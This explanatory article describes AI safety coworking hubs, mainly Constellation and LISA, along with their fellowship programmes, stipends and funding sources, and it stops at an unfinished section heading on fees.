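# Shared office hubs for AI safety fellows: Constellation, LISA and similar spaces

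## What the hubs are and who works in them

An AI safety hub is a shared office for people from many organisations who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The two largest are Constellation, in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA. Smaller ones operate in Berkeley and San Francisco. Most regular users have their own employer or grant and come for desks, meals, meeting rooms and company. The hubs also host newcomers on short funded programmes, some of whom have never held a job in the field. Constellation describes part of its purpose as "inspiring, orienting, and connecting people who are newer to the field".

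AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Technical researchers study how models arrive at their outputs, test them for dangerous abilities, and design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its users. Others work on policy, which covers laws, technical standards and agreements between governments and companies. The hubs concentrate on the worst outcomes. Constellation names three: a permanent loss of human control over civilisation to AI systems, mass deaths up to and including human extinction, and large authoritarian regimes that nobody can dislodge.

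In AI safety, a fellowship is a funded training or research programme that lasts weeks or months. The people who start one together form a cohort. MATS, a research mentorship programme with bases in Berkeley and London, pairs each newcomer with an established researcher. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp at LISA that teaches the machine learning engineering required for safety research.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then to do it. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk from AI. Much of AI safety's early funding and staff came from the movement. Many people now enter the field with no prior interest in EA, and some of them spend months in a hub among colleagues who have belonged to the movement for years. A recurring question about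 the hubs is whether those months change the newcomers' outlook.

### How a hub differs from other offices

In 2024, Solaris AI ran two floors of 1680 Mission Street in San Francisco as a coworking space for AI startups. The space made a profit, according to Manifund (2025), a funding platform for charitable projects, but Solaris did not think the business could grow to the size venture investors look for, and gave up the lease. Manifund's team took over the floors and opened a hub there called Mox. A year later, Mox was deliberately running at a loss and wanted to keep choosing private-office tenants by how well they suited the hub, even if others would pay more.

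The main difference from a commercial space, where a tenant who pays the rent can do more or less any kind of work, is that a hub selects its people first and then adjusts the price for them. LISA's founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, wrote in their founding statement that long-term residents would pay rates that depended on their circumstances and that a limited number of short-term visitors would pay nothing. They also urged people who could not afford a desk to get in touch anyway.

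A university institute employs its researchers or enrols them as students, and its senior academics largely decide what it studies. A hub has much less control over the research done there. The people who work in it answer to someone else, and two people at neighbouring desks may each think the other's research plan is mistaken. Fox and colleagues presented this as an advantage. They argued that AI safety has no settled paradigm, so the field needs many approaches at once, and that AI is advancing too fast for universities to do all the work.

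The practical half of the founders' case is the more persuasive. Someone who finishes a doctorate or a mentorship programme may find very few openings in AI safety. To carry on alone, they need a legal entity to receive grants, perhaps a visa, and colleagues. The founders gave modest examples of how colleagues help, such as installing a software package or spending ten minutes criticising a new idea. They added that some conversations about AI research raise security concerns in an ordinary shared office. The founders were asking for members and money when they made this case, and they offered no measurements, but the needs they described are easy to believe.

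In a hub, the staff of separate and sometimes competing employers share a workspace. They include people from AI companies and people whose job is to test or regulate those companies' products. In a company office, by contrast, everyone has the same employer, who sets the agenda and usually owns the results.

Some hub operators also do other work, or have planned to. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs both a hub and its own laboratory. LISA's founders planned to award research fellowships and to act as a fiscal sponsor, a legal entity that receives grants on behalf of projects too small or new to have their own.

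### Constellation

Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, and became a separate corporation in 2023. Its offices are at 2150 Shattuck Avenue, in central Berkeley. The parent body, now called Constellation Institute, has charitable tax status in the United States, and Constellation describes the research centre as one of the institute's projects.

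The institute sets out four strategies. "Mobilization" means finding able people and placing them in important jobs in the field. "Incubation" means helping founders start new organisations, and "growth" means helping existing ones. "Convening" means bringing people from different parts of the field together to cooperate. Only convening depends heavily on having a building. A recruitment agency or business incubator could do much of the other work from anywhere, so Constellation is better understood as a support organisation with a large office.

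The staff list, which had 34 names in October 2026, fits that reading. Eight people were on the research programmes team, and others ran events, advised founders or arranged visits for senior decision-makers from outside the field who wanted to learn about AI risk. The staff also included an executive chef with more than 20 years of restaurant experience, whose meals are meant to make the place somewhere people gather. Constellation's own photographs show people working on cushions under a staircase, on a couch and around a whiteboard.

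On a job board in May 2026, Constellation reported that more than 200 people used its space each week, from dozens of organisations across nonprofits, universities, industry and government, and that hundreds of other researchers made shorter visits each year. The profile was undated, so the figures may be somewhat older. The weekly figure counts everyone who passes through, not only people with a desk.

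In spring 2026 Constellation quoted praise from four of its regulars: Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group; Jaime Sevilla, who heads Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI development; Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical research; and Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell University. Sevilla particularly praised the conversation at lunch. The four give some idea of the mix of people who use the space, but Constellation chose the testimonials, so they don't show what the average user thinks of it.

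Fellows are the other large group. By October 2026 Constellation's research managers were supporting three programmes: its own Astra Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. A newcomer on the Anthropic or OpenAI programme therefore gets help from the staff of an independent nonprofit as well as from the company. Constellation also has a visiting fellowship for people who already work full-time on AI safety, and it was due to start a residency for generalists in summer 2026.

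The institute's employees come from a wider range of backgrounds than the researchers they serve. The October 2026 list included former Tesla staff, a former civil rights litigator and a former finance director of a law-related nonprofit, as well as people who had spent years in AI safety or effective altruism. Those who came from inside the field have often worked at several of its institutions, and the two main hubs share some people. Henry Sleight built up the London programme of MATS, sat on LISA's first advisory board, held an Astra Fellowship at Constellation and then joined Constellation's staff.

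### LISA

LISA opened its research centre in September 2023. Fox and colleagues gave several reasons for putting it in London. They wrote that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. The British government was interested in AI safety and had just set up an AI Safety Institute. Many capable researchers and engineers in London could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Fellowship programmes with an international intake also found British immigration rules easier than American ones.

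The first member organisations, those whose staff regularly work from a hub they do not run, were small. They included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Leap Labs, which studies what goes on inside a model (interpretability); and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. The hub also hosted programmes for new researchers: ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and an extension phase of MATS. Individual researchers worked there too. Some had links to Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London or Edinburgh, some to companies including Anthropic, and several were independent researchers living on grants.

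Residents had 24-hour access, received lunch and dinner, and could get help with immigration and finding housing. Fox and colleagues claimed that no other office in London admitted only AI safety professionals.

LISA's founders were soon planning a move to larger premises. *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA's entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales, lists its address as 25 Holywell Row, in Shoreditch on the edge of the City of London. It also records that the company was formed on 19 June 2023, three months before the centre opened, changed its name that October, and became a registered charity on 14 January 2025. The charity has two stated purposes, neither of which mentions effective altruism. The first is to advance education in AI safety, including through research and public debate, and the second is to protect the safety and health of the public by contributing to the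 safe development, use and regulation of AI.

It is harder to establish who has a desk at LISA in late 2026 than who uses Constellation. A strategy overview that LISA had online in April 2025 listed the same three organisations as the founding statement and added the Pivotal programme. But much of its text repeats the founding statement word for word, so it is weak evidence that all three were still in the building by then. The hub's event calendar is more recent. In May 2026 LISA was offering membership to individuals, organisations and programmes, so the basic mix had not changed. The calendar's listings ranged from a technical talk by Tyler Tracy on automating research into AI control (ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage) to a fireside chat with William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who founded effective altruism.

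In early December 2026, LISA agreed to rent six floors of an unfinished building in King's Cross, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). The space is 82,000 square feet, about two-fifths of the building, and LISA should move in during 2027. Krzysztof Bar, its chief executive, said that LISA had already outgrown its present office and that the new one would have room for organisations "that do not exist yet".

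At 82,000 square feet, the office is very big for a charity that began with a handful of small tenants. OpenAI took 89,000 square feet nearby in 2026, and Anthropic leased 158,000 at 1 Triton Square. LISA will have the AI companies as neighbours, which was one of the founders' original arguments for London. Much of the space is plainly a bet on growth, so its size doesn't show how many people work at LISA now.

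### FAR Labs and Mox

Two smaller hubs in the Bay Area, FAR Labs and Mox, follow the same pattern. FAR Labs and its parent organisation reported the hub's membership figures in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) and a later job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*. Mox reported its figures in fundraising appeals.

| Space | City | Operator | Opened | Size | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR Labs | Berkeley | FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | March 2023 | About 30 members within months of opening; 40 in December 2023; over 40 in October 2025 | None advertised |
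| Mox | San Francisco | Mox, which Manifund's team started | February 2025 | Over 40 members and 20,000 square feet after six weeks; 183 members and 40,000 square feet in early 2026 | None advertised |

FAR Labs has stayed roughly the same size for years. At first, most of its members came from four anchor organisations, along with some independent researchers and small teams. FAR.AI itself does technical work, such as finding weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go better than any human, so visitors to FAR Labs have a working research group nearby.

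Mox grew much faster and hosts a wider range of groups. When it opened, it said it wanted to bring people from EA and AI safety together with San Francisco's technology companies, and it cited Constellation and FAR Labs as models. By early 2026 it had expanded to all four floors of its building and had 15 private offices. Their occupants included Andon Labs, which builds organisations that AI systems run on their own; Sentient Futures, which promotes animal welfare; and a company working on what it called a preschool for robots. PIBBSS also brought 17 fellows to the building in 2025, and Mox developed its own eight-week programme for 12 people who make videos about AI safety.

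The place is less busy than its membership suggests. On a typical day in early 2026, between 50 and 80 people came to the building, which has room for more than 300 desks. This daily figure can't be compared directly with Constellation's 200 people a week.

Mox is also the most open of the four about its ties to effective altruism. It calls itself San Francisco's main community space for the movement as well as its largest AI safety coworking space, and the city's EA group meets there every two weeks. Constellation and LISA describe their aims only in terms of AI safety. A fellow at Mox will almost certainly notice the connection, while one at Constellation or LISA would encounter it only through the people, events and lunch conversations there.

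## How a fellow comes to work in a hub

Fellows reach the two largest hubs by three routes. Constellation runs some fellowships itself and provides staff and desks for others that Anthropic and OpenAI fund. LISA mainly hosts outside programmes, which pick their own people and bring them to the building for a few weeks or months. Fellows at neighbouring desks can therefore report to different organisations and have very different incomes.

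### Constellation's own fellowships

Astra is for people who want to move into AI safety full-time or start an organisation in the field. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists a stipend of $8,400 a month for five months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing for fellows in the empirical stream, who do machine learning research. Fellows in the other stream, strategy and governance, get the same stipend but have $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences instead of the computing budget, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. The current cohort runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Granted AI, a grants directory that copied the dates from Constellation's site.

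Constellation has changed its terms for fellows from round to round. When it chose the first Astra fellows in late 2023, it offered them housing and transport within Berkeley, and an Australian charity, AI Safety Support, gave each of them $15,000 for ten weeks of research, or about $6,500 a month. An old passage in Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* still lists those terms. The January 2026 cohort had three months, with a possible extension to the end of June. Fellows now get more money and a longer first term, but the 2026 terms list no housing.

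Constellation selects Astra fellows, pays them and gives them desks, but the mentors mostly work for other organisations. In November 2026 Constellation listed 11 mentors for the empirical stream, five of them from Redwood Research, Constellation's former parent. Of the 34 mentors for strategy and governance, 13 worked at Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A strategy fellow may well work for five months under someone whose employer later judges the fellow's grant application.

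Applicants to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* must already work full-time on AI safety, and they bring their own projects. The fellowship lasts three to six months and covers travel, housing in Berkeley, lunch and dinner every weekday, and access to the office at any hour. It pays no stipend, although Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help with fundraising for someone who could not otherwise come. In a 2025 call for applicants, Constellation contrasted the fellowship with "a mentorship program or a job" and said the ideal candidate had funding and either a mentor already or enough experience to work without one.

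Constellation has no compulsory activities for its Visiting Fellows, but it expects them in the office at least three days a week on average and does not allow remote participation. It takes a new group each quarter and limits each person to six months in any two years. The 2024 fellows included Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who studied how liability and insurance could make AI developers behave more responsibly.

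### An Astra fellow from application to last week

A software engineer who codes well in Python and knows the basics of machine learning and AI safety would meet the general requirements in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, although some mentors want more. The strategy and governance stream would be harder for her to join. Constellation looks for deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI in that stream, and prefers people whose research or grantmaking has involved weighing causes against each other, a central exercise in effective altruism.

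An applicant has to send a résumé and the names of at least two referees by 3 May 2026. Constellation encourages applicants to include a referee from its own network. Someone with no contacts in that network can still apply, but is probably at a slight disadvantage to a candidate whose former supervisor has a desk there.

If she passes the first screening, she takes a coding test while Constellation checks her references. She then does work tests, followed by an interview. For the strategy stream, the second stage depends on the mentor, who may set a work test or ask for writing samples. The wait between stages can be frustrating. When the user bruce announced the round on the Effective Altruism Forum, the only comment came from an applicant asking whether anyone had heard back after the coding test.

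In the previous round, successful applicants heard back on 6 November and started on 5 January. A fellow from abroad needs that time to get a visa, and Constellation supports the J-1 exchange visa and some forms of work permission for foreign students. Fellows who live in Britain can work from LISA instead. Constellation considers remote work only in rare cases.

At the start of the programme, the engineer's host organisation pitches projects to her, and she chooses one with her mentor. She then meets weekly with the mentor and, separately, with a research manager on Constellation's staff, who is her first regular contact outside the project. The research managers also support the Anthropic and OpenAI fellows, so they are well placed to know who else in the building is working on a similar problem. They include Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British government's AI Security Institute,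 and Morgan Matthews, who led organisations that tried to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

She meets most of her other contacts through the building. It hosts daily shared meals, a weekly seminar, workshops, conferences and table-top exercises, in which people act out a crisis and decide how to respond. The OpenAI fellows started on the same day as she did and can use the same workspace. Constellation advertises more than 300 weekly visitors, but elsewhere it mentions 300 weekly visits from experts. Those visits could come from fewer than 300 people, since a researcher who comes in every weekday makes five.

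Martin Soto, a former Astra fellow who went on to the AI Security Institute, recalled "endless conversations" with his mentor and everyone else at Constellation, on subjects from theoretical alignment to governance. Constellation chose to publish that recollection, and a shyer fellow might have had fewer conversations, since the timetable guarantees meetings only with the mentor and the research manager.

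Towards the end of the fellowship, Constellation's placement staff help her look for a job. Constellation expects many fellows to join organisations that take part in Astra. Michael Chen, for example, worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during his fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. By Constellation's count, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. If she would rather start something of her own, Constellation advises on hiring and fundraising, and the separate incubator described in Constellation's *Programs* offers founders four months of funding.

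Her fellowship ends on 5 February 2027. Whether she keeps coming to the office depends on what she does next. Constellation gives continuing access to established people and organisations whose work closely fits its mission. If one of them hires her, she could keep working from the office, but if she takes a job in Washington, she would probably visit only occasionally.

### Fellowships that AI companies sponsor

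Anthropic says its Fellows Program has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a research question close to the company's priorities and aim to publish the result. Anthropic researchers pitch the projects and act as mentors. The company pays the fellows and covers about $15,000 a month in computing costs.

On its page for the 2026 cohorts of its fellows programme, Anthropic called Constellation its "official recruiting partner". Constellation manages the applications and interviews, and it runs the Berkeley workspace where many of the fellows work. Candidates go through a reference check, technical assessments and a discussion of research. Over 35% of past fellows have gone on to join Anthropic, so Constellation, an independent nonprofit, has some influence over whom the company hires.

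For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month. That is about twice what Astra pays its fellows, who do similar work and who may work in the same room. But Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, who must live and have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A researcher from Brazil with no American work permit could come to Berkeley through Astra but not through Anthropic.

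OpenAI (2026) announced a newer scheme in April, a pilot to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and took applications until the same May deadline as Astra. OpenAI provides mentors, a monthly stipend and support for computing. It said it would review the applications but directed questions about them to an address at Constellation. By the end, each fellow should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for AI models).

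Fellows sponsored by an AI company are still outsiders to it. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with public tools and openly available models. Those who take a desk at Constellation spend their days around hub regulars and other fellows, only some of whom work for the sponsor.

Some company fellows never take a desk. OpenAI lets its fellows work remotely, and Anthropic is open to remote work in all three countries. Anthropic also has a shared workspace in London. Someone who held one of these fellowships therefore may not have spent time in a hub.

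The two kinds of fellowship at Constellation overlap slightly. Its list of Astra mentors includes two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all marked with an asterisk because they take fellows through their company's programme. Someone who looks into Astra can therefore end up applying to an AI company.

### Programmes that LISA hosts

LISA leaves far more to the programmes that run in its building. It offers them desks with large monitors, meeting rooms, access at all hours and a pantry stocked with breakfast food, and hosts lunchtime talks and a weekly breakfast club. Each programme chooses its own participants, finds their teachers or mentors and decides what to pay them.

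ARENA expected to take about 30 people for its ninth bootcamp, from 5 October to 6 November 2026. Its staff select them with an application form, a coding assessment and an online interview. Participants have teaching assistants instead of personal mentors. They spend most days programming in pairs on set exercises, then finish with a week-long project. The first week is optional, for people who need to revise the basics.

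One of ARENA's stated goals is to "integrate participants with the existing AI safety community", and it gives its location at LISA as one way of doing so. Participants can talk to LISA's researchers about their plans and see what the work is like day to day. But the course fills the working day and lasts only five weeks, so much of the mixing has to happen at meals and talks.

LASR Labs' next programme is longer, running for 13 weeks from 11 January to 9 April 2027. It admits people after a skills assessment and an interview. Participants spend the first week critiquing a few possible projects and then say which they prefer. LASR puts them in teams of three or four, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. Supervisors usually come from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and leading British universities.

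Pivotal's fellowship is shorter, at nine weeks, and each fellow has their own mentor. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) gives an acceptance rate of about 3%. After a written application, shortlisted candidates do a short video interview, a task for the mentor and a personal interview. Many fellows stay longer than nine weeks, because Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months of money, mentoring and workspace. In the cohort before that announcement, it granted about 90% of extension requests. With a full extension, a Pivotal fellow could be at LISA for eight months, longer than an Astra fellow's term in Berkeley.

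Pivotal's mentors are also external, and a fellow meets theirs once a week. The people at the next desks have no formal part in the fellow's project, but they are there every day, so they are easier to ask about a bug or a doubtful idea.

MATS used to place its extension fellows at LISA too, and LISA still listed it among its programmes in April 2025. By July 2026 MATS had its own London office on Central Street, rented from the coworking company Fora, as MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026) shows. ARENA's 2026 list of programmes at LISA does not include MATS.

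The extension follows MATS's main programme of 10 to 12 weeks and lasts another 6 to 12 months. A fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, extension fellows typically work from MATS's offices or other places MATS approves, so a fellow might still have a desk at LISA, but it is no longer the obvious place to go. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 people across London, Berkeley and remote locations. A programme that big can give its fellows plenty of company without a hub.

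LISA's other guests probably lost something through the move. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Callum McDougall wrote that ARENA's second course "benefited greatly" from sharing offices with MATS participants and other organisations. McDougall sat on LISA's advisory board, so he was not a neutral witness, but the benefit he described is plausible because people learning the basics could talk to people a few months ahead of them.

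### Housing and meals

Of the three current LISA programmes described here, only ARENA provides accommodation for participants. LISA does not list housing among what it offers hosted programmes.

| Programme | Usual desk | Length | Money for the fellow | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Constellation | 5 months | $8,400 a month | None listed |
| Visiting Fellowship | Constellation | 3–6 months | No stipend | Covered |
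| Anthropic Fellows | Constellation, London or remote | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | None listed |
| OpenAI Fellowship | Constellation or remote | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | None listed |
| ARENA | LISA | 4–5 weeks | No stipend | Provided |
| LASR Labs | LISA | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | None listed |
| Pivotal | LISA | 9 weeks, extension possible | £6,000 or £8,000 in total | £2,000 for people from outside London |
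| MATS extension | MATS offices or remote | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | Covered |

The MATS stipend is the one MATS advertised for its autumn 2026 cohort. Its *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the extension funding covers housing as well as a stipend.

An ARENA participant from abroad can come to London with very little money. ARENA pays for the journey and any visa, and provides a room and meals. That makes the bootcamp possible for someone who couldn't pay a deposit on a flat, or who wouldn't look for one for only five weeks. But ARENA doesn't pay participants an income, which is a drawback for anyone who has to keep paying rent at home or support a family.

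A LASR participant receives £15,000, or about £1,150 a week, plus food, flights and a desk. Participants have to find their own housing for the three months, but they can choose the area and who they live with. A junior Pivotal fellow from outside London receives £8,000 for nine weeks, including housing money, or just under £900 a week.

Pivotal's fellows at LISA get the same desks and lunches, but the hub is likely to be a much larger part of life for someone who has flown in for the summer than for a Londoner. The visitor may know nobody else in the city, while the Londoner, who gets no housing money under Pivotal's rule, can go home each evening to a partner or old friends.

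Fellows whose programme covers housing can still live apart from their colleagues. Under Constellation's older terms for Visiting Fellows, it could either provide housing or pay for it, so a private flat in Berkeley would qualify. Meals may do more to bring people together. A Visiting Fellow who takes every lunch and dinner on offer eats ten meals a week at the office. Pivotal also feeds its fellows on weekdays, so even those who live across the city eat with others in the field on most working days.

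## Who pays for the hubs

Fellows pay for very little of what they use in a hub, which includes a desk, meals and sometimes a room in Berkeley or London. Coefficient Giving is the largest known funder of both of the largest hubs. It made all the grants below under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's staff decided which organisations to support and "recommended" grants, most of which Good Ventures paid. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. The foundation lists two of LISA's grants, *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* and *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, and credits Open Philanthropy with recommending both.

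| Hub | Award | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | $3,000,000 | June 2023 | Office space |
| Constellation | $3,200,000 | After June 2023 | General support |
| Constellation | $16,750,000 in two grants | June 2024 | Programmes and running costs |
| LISA | $237,000 | Undated | General support |
| LISA | £640,000 over two years | Undated | Coworking space |
| LISA | £563,600 | July 2024 | General support |
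| LISA | £1,268,000 | March 2025 | General support |
| FAR Labs | $280,000 | Undated | Office space |

The awards to Constellation total $22.95 million. LISA's total about $3.4 million at the exchange rates Open Philanthropy used, so Constellation has received nearly seven times as much.

### Grants to Constellation

Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* describes an office where people from roughly 20 organisations worked on projects "aimed at improving the long-run future of humanity". Some Open Philanthropy staff worked there too. They would have known from experience whether the office was good, but their presence also meant that Open Philanthropy was subsidising a place its own employees used.

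The $3.2 million award was for general support, and by then Open Philanthropy was calling Constellation an independent research centre. The two grants listed under June 2024 are much larger together, making up 73% of the total. Open Philanthropy intended them for research, workshops on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), residencies and fellowships, and for the running costs of these activities. The original grant for office space makes up 13%, so most of the money has gone to Constellation as an organisation that runs programmes.

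Open Philanthropy filed the two large grants under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". By that description, it was paying to bring more people into the field as well as to fund research.

Constellation has probably raised more since then. The large grants are over two years old, and in autumn 2026 Constellation had more than 30 staff and a new Astra cohort. On the current terms, an Astra fellow in the empirical stream costs about $117,000 in stipend and computing over five months, not including office space or food.

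### Constellation's tax returns

Constellation took in $5,958,891 and spent $2,812,000 in 2023, leaving a surplus of about $3.1 million. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* takes these figures from Constellation's first Form 990, the public financial return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service every year.

The largest item, 73% of Constellation's income, was $4,341,360 in money and other assets from Redwood Research. Redwood had held these for Constellation while the hub was one of its projects, and transferred them when the hub became a separate corporation. Services brought in another $1,062,306, or 18%. Almost all of the remaining 9% came from other grants and donations.

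The transfer from Redwood may include part of the $3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in June 2023. Constellation was still a Redwood project then, so the money would have gone to Redwood first. Cause IQ's description of the transfer also mentions a grant to Redwood restricted to Constellation's use. If so, any money Redwood had not yet spent would have appeared a second time, as income for the new corporation.

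Adding the $3 million grant to the $4.34 million transfer would therefore probably count some of the same money twice. The transfer was $1.34 million larger, so the grant can't account for all of it. Cause IQ doesn't name the original donor of the restricted money, so it isn't certain that the two overlap.

The figures for 2024 are less reliable. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists income of $12.6 million and assets of $18.3 million. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* lists the same assets but income of $13.1 million, and gives no year for either figure. The matching assets suggest that both sites used the same return. Nonprofits report both gross receipts and total revenue on Form 990, and total revenue is lower because certain costs are subtracted, so the two sites may have copied different lines. The lower income figure is safer to use because Lucido Data gives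 a year for it. On either figure, Constellation's income more than doubled in a year.

Lucido Data also shows zero expenses in both years. That must be a gap in its data, since Constellation spent $2.8 million in 2023.

Constellation's assets grew by about $13.8 million during 2024, more than its entire income for the year. It also had salaries and rent to pay, so some of the new assets must have matching liabilities. A long office lease would have this effect, because American accounting rules treat it as both an asset and a debt. Grant money that arrived before Constellation could count it as income would have the same effect. Constellation therefore had a good deal less than $18.3 million to spend if its funders left.

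Constellation's income for 2024 is also smaller than the $16.75 million award that Open Philanthropy listed under June of that year, so Constellation must have recorded some of the award in a later year.

The Internal Revenue Service received Constellation's 2023 return on 15 November 2024, the last day allowed with an extension. With the same extension, the 2025 return would have been due in mid-November 2026, and public copies often take months to appear. The 2025 return should show how much Constellation earned from services in the first year of Anthropic's fellowship. It may not show who paid, because charities can withhold donors' names from the public version and don't have to list their customers.

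### LISA's grants and accounts

Open Philanthropy awarded LISA £640,000 over two years for a coworking space and $237,000 in general support. Two later general support grants have almost the same title but are separate awards. Good Ventures dates the first, for £563,600, to July 2024. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* dates the second, which was more than twice as large at £1,268,000, to March 2025 and describes it as following the July award.

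In July 2024 Open Philanthropy described LISA as a research centre that makes AI safer by "supporting and empowering the London AI safety community". As with the large grants to Constellation, the funder was mainly paying to strengthen a group of people, and it let them choose what to research.

LISA's own finances were thin at the time. Endole's company data page *Safe Ai London Ltd* summarises its first accounts, which run to 30 June 2024. LISA had five employees, debts of £213,990 and assets of £517,020, of which only £25,770 was cash in the bank. British law lets small companies leave turnover out of their public accounts, and LISA did so.

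That much cash would not have covered five people's pay and the rent on a London office for long. The £563,600 award came the following month. LISA may have known it was coming, and some of its other assets may have been payments due soon, so the low balance doesn't prove that it was in trouble. But a charity with so little cash is in a weak position to turn down a funder's conditions.

LISA's next accounts should look very different because they cover the year to June 2025, which includes both general support awards, totalling £1,831,600. Those accounts were due at Companies House, the British company register, by 31 March 2026. In September 2025 the Charity Commission had no income or spending figures for LISA, which had been a charity for eight months.

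Residents' contributions are also hard to work out. LISA's founders planned to vary rates with people's circumstances, so multiplying a standard price by the number of desks won't give the total. Because LISA left turnover out of its accounts, the share of its costs that residents covered in the first year is unknown.

The King's Cross lease will cost far more than these grants provide. At £50 a square foot, a low guess for a new office in that part of London, 82,000 square feet would cost £4.1 million a year before taxes, food or staff. That is more than Open Philanthropy's four awards to LISA combined. Landlords often offer rent-free months, and LISA can charge the organisations it brings in. Even so, it must either have secured much larger grants or expect to earn far more from its members.

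### FAR Labs and Mox

Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — FAR Labs Office Space* reproduces the text of Open Philanthropy's $280,000 grant for FAR Labs, the smaller Berkeley hub. FAR Labs had 40 members in December 2023, so the grant comes to $7,000 per member, which would not cover much in an office that serves lunch and dinner every day. Members' fees or FAR.AI's other income must cover the rest.

Longterm Wiki lists five more grants to FAR.AI from 2023 to 2025, worth about $4.9 million in all, none labelled as money for the office. FAR.AI later announced a much larger sum in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI Safety Research*. It said the commitments would help it get through changes in the funding climate and keep its research independent while it worked with AI companies and governments.

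Most of that money is presumably for research, but FAR Labs still benefits because its parent, FAR.AI, has several funders and could keep the office open for a while if one withdrew. A hub that is its own charity has no parent to fall back on. Mox has asked donors to cover the losses it chose to run.

### What AI companies pay

Anthropic and OpenAI very probably pay Constellation for its work on their fellowships, since a charity would be unlikely to do all this for free. But Constellation doesn't give the terms when it describes the work, so the payments could range from a modest fee that covers costs to a substantial part of its income.

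Constellation's early accounts don't resolve the question. Both fellowships began after 2023, so the $1.06 million it earned from services that year came from another source, most likely desk fees. If the roughly 20 organisations in the office in mid-2023 paid all of it, they paid an average of about $53,000 each, though larger teams would have paid more than lone researchers.

Much of what a company spends on a fellow doesn't have to pass through the hub. Anthropic's pay and computing budget for a fellow in the United States come to about $31,700 a month. Anthropic can pay the fellow directly and buy the computing from a cloud provider, so Constellation would only need to charge for recruitment, management and the desk.

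Income of this kind would make Constellation less dependent on Coefficient Giving and more dependent on the AI companies. Some people in the building test those companies' models or argue for stricter rules on them. If Anthropic or OpenAI paid for a large part of the office, Constellation's managers would have a financial reason to hesitate before giving a desk to one of that company's harsher critics. There is no evidence that the managers have hesitated for this reason, but outsiders can't judge how strong the incentive is without knowing the terms.

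Constellation's fellows have had at least one other outside funder, AI Safety Support, which paid the first Astra cohort.

### What a large funder can control

A grantmaker has the most power before it pays, when it decides whether to give, how much, for how long and for what purpose. After that, its power depends largely on whether the grant is restricted, meaning the recipient must spend it on a stated purpose.

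When Constellation separated from Redwood, Redwood could not keep the money it held for the hub and spend it on its own research, because that money was restricted. LISA likewise had to spend the £640,000 on a coworking space. A hub can decide for itself how to spend general support. LISA could use its 2024 and 2025 grants for rent, staff or a new programme, as long as the spending served its charitable purposes.

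Neither kind of grant gives the funder direct control over the research. If Coefficient Giving thinks a resident's project is a waste of time, it can't get the hub's managers to change the project, because the resident answers to a separate employer.

However, the funder may also support that employer. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,256,600 for Arcadia Impact, a London organisation whose projects include LASR Labs, which LISA hosts. The same grant supports effective altruism groups in London, another shared office called LEAH, and an Arcadia project called Safe AI London, which is separate from Safe AI London Ltd, the company behind LISA. Open Philanthropy also supports the building where the LASR programme takes place.

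A funder with this many grants in one place can do a lot of damage by leaving. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI safety work in London, LISA could lose its own grant and then the tenants who relied on the same source. LISA's managers know this, so when a renewal is coming up, they are likely to propose programmes they expect the funder to like, even if the funder has never asked for them. Any seats the funder's staff hold on a hub's board would add to this influence.

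The funder also has reasons to hold back. It wants researchers from many organisations, including some it doesn't fund, to use the building, and they may stay away from an office that seems to belong to a single donor. It also has few alternatives. If LISA was the only London office just for AI safety professionals, as its founders claimed, a funder that fell out with it might have had to start a new one.

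### What fees change

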